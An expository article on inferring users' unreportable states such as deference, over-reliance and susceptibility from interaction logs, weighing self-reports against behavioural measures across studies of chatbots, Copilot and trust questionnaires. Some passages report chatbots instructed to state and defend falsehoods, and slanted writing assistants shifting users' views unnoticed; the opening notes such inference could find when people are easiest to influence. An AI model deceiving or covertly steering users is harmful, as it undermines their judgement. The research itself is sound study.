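# Inferring States That Users Cannot Report: Predicting Deference, Acceptance of Suggestions and Vulnerability from Behaviour

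## What it means to infer a state that a person cannot report

Inferring a person's state from behaviour means using a record of what they did to estimate the condition they were in at the time, such as deferring to a machine or doubting it. People who build AI assistants want these estimates so they can step in when a user is about to accept a mistake. The same estimates would help anyone trying to find when a person is easiest to influence.

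Suppose a user planning a trip to Copenhagen asks a chatbot what a museum charges for admission, and the chatbot gives a wrong price. The user pastes it into the itinerary and later says they checked it, but the log records only four seconds between the answer and the paste.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to state falsehoods, such as wrong admission prices in Copenhagen, and to justify them if a participant asked. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds without input. Participants also described their strategies in a questionnaire, so the researchers could compare each person's logged behaviour with their own account.

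Four seconds is too short to find the museum's website and read its price list, so if that is what the user meant by "checked", they did not do it before pasting. This does not establish that the user lied. They may have remembered a price from an earlier visit, or looked it up later on a phone, where the extension could not record it. They may also sincerely think that skimming the answer was checking it. The log is consistent with all of these explanations and does not show whether the user exercised any judgement of their own.

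### States, traces and labels

A *state* is a condition of a person at a given time that has to be inferred because nobody observes it directly. A *behavioural trace* is a recorded action or its timing, such as the paste or the four-second gap. A *self-report* is anything people say about their own states, causes or past behaviour, such as the user's claim to have checked. To infer states from traces, researchers usually train a predictive model on examples. Each example needs a *label*, the value that the model learns to output and that training treats as true. *Ground truth* is the standard for judging whether a prediction is right. In practice, researchers often use the label as ground truth, which is convenient but causes many problems.

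A label can be a poor measure of a person's state at a given moment. Liu and colleagues cut each session into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second, and labelled every window with the participant's over-reliance score for the whole task. A fifteen-minute task yields about 840 one-minute windows. If someone read carefully for ten minutes and then pasted blindly, both periods would get the same label. The researchers chose this method to see how local behaviour relates to the overall result, but the labels used to train the model don't show whether a participant was over-relying in any particular minute.

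A *behaviour model* is a model trained on behavioural traces to predict what a person will do in a given situation. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) presents one for AI-assisted decisions and reports that it predicts accurately even with limited training data. The paper also argues that black-box models of this kind reveal little about the thinking behind a decision. This limits what they can show about deference. The log shows within seconds whether a user accepted a suggestion as predicted, but no logged event settles whether the user was deferring, so predicting acceptance well is not enough to measure deference.

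The gap between actions and states is easy to see in programming. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes code as the programmer types. Its telemetry (the automatic usage record) shows when a suggestion appears and when the programmer accepts it, rejects it or browses to another. Between these events, it records only elapsed time. The researchers therefore showed 21 programmers videos of their own sessions and had them label each interval with one of twelve states. Verifying suggestions, which the telemetry does not record, took up the most time, an average of 22.4% of the session.

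### Why the person cannot say

Those programmers could answer because they were asked within minutes and had a video in front of them. There are four reasons why even the person who should know best cannot answer some other questions.

People often don't know what caused their choice. They can offer a reason, but it may be a guess. The Copenhagen user might have taken the price because the chatbot wrote fluently and at length, two things that Liu and colleagues say users mistake for accuracy. If asked, the user would say that the price looked right. That would be true, but it would leave out the fluency that made the price look right. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about trust in general: people form impressions of competence from minimal cues, often automatically, and irrelevant features can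 mislead them.

People fail to notice other events, or forget them before anyone asks. In a ranking task, Liu and colleagues found a cluster of heavily over-reliant participants who switched between the chatbot and the answer sheet three or four times in ten seconds, which people rarely keep count of. Mozannar and colleagues kept their tasks to about twenty minutes so that participants would remember what they had done, but participants still pressed an "I don't know" button 353 times, compared with 3,137 usable labels. Most of those presses came from unclear video or from intervals too short to judge. A better recording can remedy this kind of ignorance.

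It is no remedy when the state exists only as a statistic over many episodes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr[final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own]

γ covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, the final choice doesn't show whom the person followed. Someone with γ = 0.8 sides with the AI in 80 of every 100 disagreements. They may remember siding with it on a particular occasion, but the 80% rate is a pattern across many decisions, so they could not have noticed and described it during any one of them.

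Finally, the state may be a counterfactual, namely what the person would have decided without the advice. Two people may both give a wrong answer after wrong advice, when one would have been wrong anyway and the other had the right answer before seeing the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) tabulate the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. They note that an older convention in the field counts both people as over-reliant, whereas a newer one counts only the person who abandoned a correct answer. A log that begins with the advice is the same for both. Asking them doesn't help much, because they now have the advice in mind when they try to work out what they would have said.

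A user who knows that they didn't check but says that they did is a different case. Participants in the chatbot experiment had some motive to do this, because the researchers had warned them that their pay might fall if they did not take the work seriously. Such a user could answer honestly, and might do so if given anonymity or a different incentive. A later admission would confirm the inference. The user is also better able to object, because they know what the software has inferred and whether it is correct, whereas a person who cannot observe the state cannot contest a wrong inference about it, at least not from memory.

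### Words that come apart

Seven terms in this field overlap enough that writers swap them freely. Each names something different, and each can occur without its neighbour.

| Term | Meaning | A case where it parts from a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude or belief about how far they can depend on a system | Trust without reliance: a driver thinks the navigation app excellent and takes the familiar road anyway |
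| Reliance | Acting on a system's output, whatever the attitude | Reliance without trust: a clerk doubts the office software but has to file what it produces |
| Over-reliance | Following a system's output when it is wrong | Over-reliance without deference: a traveller looks up the chatbot's price, finds the same wrong figure on an outdated page, and uses it |
| Deference | Letting a system's judgement take the place of one's own without checking it independently | Deference without over-reliance: a student pastes an unread answer that happens to be right |
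| Acceptance | The single recorded act of taking up a suggestion, for example by pressing Tab | Acceptance without deference: a programmer presses Tab to see the code in colour, then tests it |
| Vulnerability | A lasting or passing condition that makes harm from an influence or interaction more likely | Vulnerability without susceptibility: a gambler in debt sees a betting offer and it changes nothing |
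| Susceptibility | How much a particular influence changes a particular person's belief or choice, compared with its absence | Susceptibility without vulnerability: a rested expert with nothing at stake moves an estimate a long way on a stranger's number |

There is evidence of gaps between trust and reliance in both directions. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. This difference is easy to miss because many researchers also use "trust" for the behaviour. Everett and colleagues call revising a judgement after advice "trusting behaviour", and note that other authors call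 it persuasion. Under the table's definitions, it is reliance. "Vulnerability" also has another meaning. Psychologists commonly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which means exposing oneself to a possible loss and has little to do with being in debt or distress.

Programmers often press Tab to accept a suggestion and test the code afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues call this state "deferring thought for later", a confusing name because it means postponing the check, which is close to the opposite of deference. The programmers they studied accepted code unread because they wanted syntax highlighting, or because Copilot was writing a function line by line and no single line made sense alone. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. A metric that treats every press of Tab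 as agreement would count these provisional acceptances as endorsements.

Over-reliance is the most disputed of the seven. The table follows the usual practice of judging it case by case, which Guo and colleagues think leads to contradictions. If a system is right nine times in ten, and a user does worse alone and cannot tell which outputs are wrong, the sensible policy is to follow the system every time. Over 100 cases the user then follows ten wrong outputs, which are ten instances of over-reliance under the usual definition. Guo and colleagues would count none, because for them a person over-relies only if they rely on the system more than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. Their objection seems right as a judgement of the person's policy. The case-by-case definition is still used because it is simple to apply, requiring only the output, the correct answer and what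 the person did.

### Measuring the pull of advice

The standard way to recover the missing counterfactual is to collect it in advance. In the *judge-advisor design* a participant, the judge, makes an estimate. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, human or machine, and gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge has travelled:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

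Someone who first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, used this design with 89 people, who judged the proportions of blue and orange in a field of pixels, saw a bot's estimate, answered again and were then shown the true proportion. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. That is below the 0.5 they regard as rational because averaging imperfect estimates reduces error. The weight was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice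 and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. They could not rule out publication bias, and their checks suggested that the true average may be somewhat lower.

An average like this is easy to misread because, as Love and colleagues explain, a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. They describe an earlier study in which the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. Their own study had enough trials to examine each participant separately, and plain averaging was the most common pattern. Two people with a mean weight of 0.3 can therefore need quite different handling. If someone fully accepts three recommendations in ten and ignores the rest, rather than giving each a little weight, it is useful to predict which ones they will accept.

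The ratio also breaks down in some cases. If the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero, and nobody can tell whether the judge kept that answer or followed the advice. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia with a control group, had to discard 2.33% of answers for this reason. If the advice is only slightly different from the first answer, small movements produce extreme values. For example, if the first answer is 40 and the advice is 41, a final answer of 42 gives a weight of 2. A judge who moves away from the advice, going from 40 to 35 when the adviser says 60, has a weight of −0.25. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers typically record such negative weights as zero, which hides the movement away from the advice and biases the average towards advice-taking, though they think the problem is usually small.

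Some studies fit the weights statistically instead. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates how final forecasts combine a person's initial judgement with the advice shown, and puts the pooled weight on an "enterprise AI" at 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). When participants also saw a recommendation from a "personal AI", the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise system, 0.28 for the personal one and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. These coefficients describe the forecasts taken together, so comparing 0.65 with the pooled 0.39 does not show that people now rely more on advice.

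This arithmetic requires a first answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments had participants decide before seeing the AI's advice. Everyday use doesn't include that step. The Copenhagen user opened the chatbot because they had no price in mind, or at least never wrote one down. An assistant could demand a guess first, but the experimenter would then be measuring someone who has already committed to an answer, which changes the behaviour they hoped to observe. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of 130 people solving brain teasers, those who had to attempt each problem before turning to ChatGPT went on to use more prompts. They also outperformed both the people who had ChatGPT from the start and those who had no help. *Decoding AI's Nudge* notes that people who deliberate first may also reject more good advice.

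A partial substitute is to measure how accurately people answer comparable questions without help. Suppose they get 70% right alone and 85% right when the AI displays the correct answer. If nobody drops a right answer that the AI agrees with, the extra 15 points must come from the 30% who would have been wrong, so about half of those switched. This is a reasonable estimate for a group, but it does not show which of the people who answered correctly had switched.

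### How a classifier scores a state

A *classifier* is a model that sorts examples into classes, here "deferring" and "not deferring". Many classifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1. A simple one might compute z = 2 − 0.2 × (seconds between answer and paste) and convert the result with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of four seconds gives z = 1.2 and p = 0.77, while a gap of twenty seconds gives p = 0.12. The 2 and the 0.2 are invented for this example. In a real system, training adjusts such numbers until the outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. A score of 0.77 is a probability only if about 77 of every 100 episodes with that score are labelled "deferring". Someone must then choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software acts.

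Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 episodes, 100 of which are labelled "deferring". The classifier flags 80 of those 100, and also 90 of the other 900. *Sensitivity* is the share of labelled episodes it catches, here 80%. *Specificity* is the share of the other episodes it correctly leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Accuracy* is the share of all episodes it classifies correctly, here 89%. A program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate but useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects a rare state. Only 80 of the 170 flags are correct, so more than half of any warnings based on them would go to people who weren't deferring.

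Studies often also report the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen "deferring" episode scores higher than a randomly chosen episode from the other class, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.8 therefore means that the classifier puts about one such pair in five in the wrong order, not that 80% of its decisions are right. The AUC does not depend on the threshold or on how rare the state is, so a developer cannot work out from it alone how many warnings would be false.

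These figures all measure agreement with the labels. If the developer had labelled each episode by asking the user "did you check?", a model would be scored as correct for predicting that the Copenhagen user checked the price. Finding out whether the user did check requires evidence other than the label.

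## Why people's own accounts are an unreliable standard, and when they are the better one

Users' own accounts are more reliable as labels for some questions than for others. People can say fairly accurately which features of a home mattered to them when they chose it, but they are bad at saying whether a tool saved them time. Behavioural measures also have faults, and their noise explains some of the weak agreement between what people say and what they do.

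### Reasons for a choice

Much of the modern doubt about self-report goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

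Many of those denials may have been true. If position had no effect, each pair should have drawn about 25% of the choices. The two right-hand pairs together drew 21 points more than the expected 50%, so position must have changed the choice of at least a fifth of the shoppers, though this figure is rough because there were so few of them. The others could have been right to deny it, and nobody can tell which shoppers were wrong about the cause of their choice.

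Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who have to give a reason for a choice use a general theory of what makes a good reason, and so cite something like the quality of the knit. A stranger who had watched the choice could do the same, so on this view the chooser has no special authority about why they made it.

People sometimes give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials, or about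 a quarter counting those who later said they had suspected something. On the rest, they defended the choice as their own, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

This effect is called choice blindness. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, experiments have extended it to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements. The same paper also cites evidence that people often have reasonable access to what drives their decisions. The two findings are compatible. Choice blindness shows that a person can give a fluent, sincere reason without consulting the real one, so fluency and sincerity don't show that the reason is correct. It tells us less about how accurate people's reasons are when the photograph has not been swapped.

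### Memory of what one did

People's reports of what they did can be inaccurate too, although they seem safer than reports of why they did it. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Douglas Parry, Brittany Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 comparisons between people's estimates of their phone, computer and social media use and logs of that use. The average correlation was 0.38, so the estimates account for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use. Questionnaires on "problematic" use had a lower correlation with logs, about 0.25, but this is less clearly a failure because they ask about things like losing control, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

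Working with an AI assistant raises a further memory problem, which is whose idea something was. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people in the US and the UK think up five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write one sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences they worked with a chatbot, so every combination occurred. About a week later the researchers showed them their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they recognised, participants said whether they had produced the idea, and the sentence, alone or with AI support. The researchers' statistical model gives these chances of a correct answer:

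| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is worse than tossing a coin. When people had put an idea from the chatbot session into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as theirs, probably because many of them were inferring its source from the text. When asked about their strategies, 58.2% mentioned writing style, and a sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was theirs too. A second model, which separates memory from guessing, fits this explanation. It estimates that participants remembered the source for 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences, and otherwise guessed.

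Keeping only the confident answers would not solve this problem here. Average confidence was 80 out of 100 for the ideas people got wrong most often, compared with 85 for the ideas they got right most often. Within the first group, confidence was slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones (a correlation of −0.09).

The experiment's own labels can also be wrong, because it scores answers against the condition people were in. Participants in the AI condition had to paste in text from the chatbot, but they could have typed their own idea into the chat first and pasted back the chatbot's version. Anyone who did this and later claimed the idea as their own would be scored as wrong. This probably explains only a small part of the gap of more than 50 points, but it shows that even a controlled experiment does not fully record where an idea came from.

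### Whether the tool helped

Users are also poor judges of how much a tool helped them. The best-known evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off than the developers, as economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

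METR's 19% figure itself relies on self-report, because the developers recorded how long each task had taken them. They were a usable source for that because they had just done the work, but a bad source for how long the same task would have taken without AI, because they had not done it that way. METR could estimate that time only as an average over many randomised tasks.

Some errors in the recorded times also cancel out. The effect is a ratio:

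S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If every developer understated all their times by 10%, both averages would shrink by the same factor and S would not change. An error matters only if using AI changes its size, for example if waiting for a model's answer doesn't feel like working. As a partial safeguard, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the total time worked.

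This trial does not show that AI slows programmers down today. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

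In this case, self-report revealed the weakness of the behavioural measure. METR learned about the withheld tasks from developers, and its belief that they are faster now than in early 2025 rests on conversations with them. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggest recent models do speed developers up materially, while calling the trial method "now unreliable". Developers' estimates of their own speedup are still not trustworthy, but the randomised trial that used to check them has become harder to run.

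People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much faster they work, because the two answers can differ. Suppose a researcher has AI build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand. The speedup is huge, but the added value may be small if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI. A correct answer to one question can therefore mislead someone who wanted the answer to the other.

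### Being influenced without knowing it

Advice can also change what people believe without their noticing. Maurice Jakesch, Advait Bhat and colleagues (2023) showed this with an older model, GPT-3, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others had an autocomplete assistant set to favour one side. People with a slanted assistant wrote more in favour of its side and leaned the same way in a later opinion survey, though most did not notice the slant.

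*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other social issues in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. As before, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of both the bias and its effect on them. Attitudes shifted more when people wrote with the assistant than when they read similar suggestions as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

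A participant who called slanted suggestions balanced was wrong, and the researchers could check this for each participant. A participant who said "it didn't change my mind" is in the same position as the shoppers. If the whole average shift came from a third of the participants, the other two thirds would be right to say it didn't change their minds. But no participant can tell which group they belong to without knowing what they would have thought without the suggestions.

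For the same reason, users' approval is a poor test of whether an influence was harmless. Users have given high ratings to conversations that researchers classed as disempowering, and people often don't notice when someone has altered an AI system's explanations to steer them.

### Trust questionnaires against behaviour

If people misjudge what influenced them, their answers about trust might also be a poor guide to how much they rely on a system. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared reported trust with reliance directly. Its 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. They then filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the system.

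Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the participant's final answer matched the AI's (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35). About half of the participants had to answer once before seeing the AI's prediction, so the researchers could also calculate their switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. This also correlated with reported trust at 0.25 (0.09 to 0.39). Researchers usually want a correlation above 0.5, or even 0.7, before accepting that two measures capture the same thing, so Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct constructs.

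There are good reasons to expect reported trust to differ from behaviour. A participant who would have given the AI's answers anyway has a high agreement rate whether or not they trust it. Participants who said they knew little about the subject also reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much, perhaps because they had nothing better to go on. In these cases both the questionnaire and the behaviour may be accurate. Raees and Papangelis warn that perceived trust can be an inaccurate measure because users may misperceive how trustworthy a system is. That is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the system, but a user who trusts a bad system and says so has still reported their attitude correctly.

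The behavioural measure can also affect what it measures. Calculating a switch rate requires participants to answer before they see the AI's prediction. Those who had to do so were more likely to accept its wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction straight away, although earlier research had suggested the opposite.

A developer may care more about which of two measures predicts what a user will do next than about whether the measures agree. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed three experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. At each building, the robot advised them whether to put on protective gear. Participants had completed the Disposition to Trust Inventory, a 12-item questionnaire, before the search. The paper compared how well the questionnaire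 and whether a participant followed the robot's first recommendation each predicted how often that participant followed the rest. The table gives the share of the variation in later compliance that each statistical model explains.

| Experiment | Participants | Experimental conditions alone | With the inventory added | With the first choice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 42.0% | 42.2% | 45.2% |
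| 2 | 53 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 148 | 4.0% | 9.6% | 12.5% |

In all three experiments, people's first choice predicted their later compliance better than the trust inventory did. In the third, people who followed the first recommendation went on to follow about 12 percentage points more of the others. The inventory helped predict later compliance only in that experiment, where each extra point of general trust went with about 5 percentage points less compliance, the opposite of the expected direction. It did not predict the first choice in any of the three.

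This is good evidence against using that inventory for this purpose, but much weaker evidence against self-report in general. The inventory includes items such as whether "most folks keep their promises", but none about robots. Its designers made it for online shopping and tested it against what people said they would do. The first choice, by contrast, is a sample of the behaviour the researchers wanted to predict, from the same person in the same task. The comparison would have been fairer if they had asked participants after the first building how much they trusted this robot.

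The behavioural predictors didn't always work, either. In the second experiment, compliance over the whole first mission of 15 buildings predicted nothing about the later missions, even though the first choice alone did. Participants met a different robot on each mission and the sample was small, so it is hard to know which result to believe.

### Noise in the behavioural measure

Studies in many areas of psychology find only weak correlations between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and researchers often blame the questionnaires. Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht (2020) argue in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* that the tasks are partly to blame. They also point out that a task records how someone responds to one structured situation, while a questionnaire usually asks how they behave across many situations in ordinary life.

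Their complaint about the tasks concerns *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Many laboratory tasks have low reliability because experimenters like tasks that affect nearly everybody in the same way, which makes the effect easy to detect. But if everybody reacts alike, there is little real difference to measure, and chance makes up most of the variation.

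Chance weakens correlations by a predictable amount. A correlation is the covariance of two measures (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random error leaves the covariance unchanged on average and makes both standard deviations larger, so the correlation shrinks. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

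Suppose the true correlation between an attitude and a behavioural tendency is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the task. The square root of 0.8 × 0.4 is 0.57, so the researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.57, or 0.34. Squaring 0.34 would lead the researcher to conclude that the attitude accounts for 12% of the variation in behaviour, when it accounts for 36% of the variation in the underlying tendency.

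In the trust study, Spillner and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 0.733 over 15 decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.125 across participants. If every participant had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing on every case, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.114. Luck could therefore account for up to 83% of the variance in agreement rates, which would leave them with a reliability of only 0.17. With that reliability, and an assumed reliability of 0.9 for the trust questionnaire, the observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.64 (0.25 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.17)).

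That is close to a worst case. Some of the student cases were surely easier than others, which reduces the role of luck. If the agreement rate had a reliability of 0.35, the corrected correlation would be about 0.45. Both figures are well above 0.25, and fifteen decisions per person are too few to establish that trust and reliance are only weakly related. The correlation of 0.70 between the agreement rate and the switch rate does not settle this, because both rates come from the same 15 decisions and a lucky run would raise them together.

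Correcting a correlation for attenuation does not help an assistant predict a user's next decision, because that decision contains all the noise that the correction removes. The corrected correlation is useful for judging whether an attitude and a tendency are related, but the uncorrected one is a better guide to how well a questionnaire would predict the recorded behaviour.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Renato Frey, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, reports of risky habits, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. When 109 of them took the measures again six months later, the questionnaire scores were more stable than the task scores. Different questionnaires also gave much more consistent results than different tasks did, so a researcher who treated one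 task as ground truth could have judged the same person differently by choosing another.

A measure of a lasting trait should be stable, but stability doesn't prove accuracy, because someone with a fixed and mistaken view of themselves would give the same answers twice. A measure of a passing state, such as deferring to a chatbot at a given moment, would be useless if it gave the same reading six months later.

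### What people know about their own choices

The strongest recent evidence for self-report comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which tests Nisbett and Wilson's claim more carefully than they could. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films. Each option was rated on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with estimates of the weights people had actually used, which they got by fitting models to the choices.

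The researchers calculated the correlation between each participant's reported and fitted weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on films. Many participants had chosen by a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also described the experiments on homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32.

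Morris and colleagues tested whether people were only doing what a stranger could do by showing each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did well, but the choosers' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against the strong version of Nisbett and Wilson's view. The choosers may have been introspecting, or they may have known things about their tastes that the observers did not. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge fully explains the difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

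They also criticise the early tests of self-knowledge for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results. Only about 40% of their own participants did this. The others used shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single attribute or choosing the option that was better on more attributes. A researcher who fits the wrong model to someone's choices will get the wrong weights and then mark an accurate self-report as mistaken.

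People were worse at saying which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified the whole combination correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how much insight people feel they have did not predict who would be accurate, and neither did any other measure.

These results come from conditions that favour self-knowledge. Participants saw the attributes in a table and were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. The standard for judging their accuracy was also inferred from behaviour, and that inference depended on the models being roughly right. Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the models would make people look less accurate than they are, so they treat their figures as a lower bound.

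The results of this experiment and the stocking experiment are compatible. This one tested factors such as size and traffic, which people have in mind while choosing, whereas the stocking experiment tested position on a table, which influences people without their treating it as a consideration. The Copenhagen user could probably say how much the price mattered to the plan for the day, but not how much the chatbot's fluency mattered.

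### Which questions to ask

People can easily report some facts that the log doesn't record. The Copenhagen user knows whether they looked up the price on a phone, and a programmer knows why they pressed Tab. It is sensible to ask people about their intentions, doubts, goals and anything that happened off the screen, and to do so soon afterwards. Their answers are less useful when the question is about a cause they never considered or what would have happened otherwise.

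| Question to the user | How well people answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these features mattered to your choices? | Well, when the features are in plain view | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 with fitted weights (Morris and colleagues) |
| What procedure did you use to choose? | Better than chance, but more often wrong than right | 35% to 47% fully correct (Morris and colleagues) |
| Did something you never considered affect your choice? | Badly | Almost all shoppers denied an effect of position (Nisbett and Wilson) |
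| Did you write this sentence yourself? | Fairly well after a week | 79% to 92% correct (Zindulka and colleagues) |
| Was this idea yours or the AI's? | Well if they worked alone, badly if they reworded the AI's idea | 92% against 38% correct (Zindulka and colleagues) |
| How much do you use your phone or social media? | Roughly at best | Correlation of 0.38 with logs (Parry and colleagues) |
| Did the AI save you time? | Badly | Developers estimated 20% less time when tasks took 19% more (Becker and colleagues) |
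| Were the AI's suggestions slanted? | Badly | Most participants did not notice (Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues) |
| How much do you trust this system? | Probably well as a report of attitude, but it is a weak guide to reliance | Correlation of 0.25 with agreement, before correction for noise (Spillner and colleagues) |
| What were you trying to do, and did you check elsewhere? | Usually better than a log can, if asked soon and with no reason to lie | The log does not record intentions or off-screen checks |

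## Predicting whether a suggestion will be accepted

When a code editor shows a programmer a suggestion, it usually records within seconds whether they accepted it. The company behind the tool therefore collects labels for this one behaviour continually, without relying on self-report. This makes acceptance one of the easiest behaviours to predict, and a good test of how much we can learn about a person from a successful prediction.

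### From keystroke to label

The process starts with a trigger, usually a pause in typing. The software then collects *features*, the measurable inputs to a predictive model. Some describe the context, such as the programming language or the characters just before the cursor. Others describe the programmer's history, such as whether they accepted the previous suggestion. A classifier uses these features to estimate the probability p that the programmer will accept the suggestion, and the software uses p to decide whether to show it. If the suggestion is shown, the programmer's response becomes a label for the next round of training.

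GitHub Copilot was using a simple model to filter its suggestions by 2022. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), Parth Thakkar found that Copilot computed a score from 11 features by logistic regression and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues don't know what the score was trained to predict, but their best guess is the chance of acceptance.

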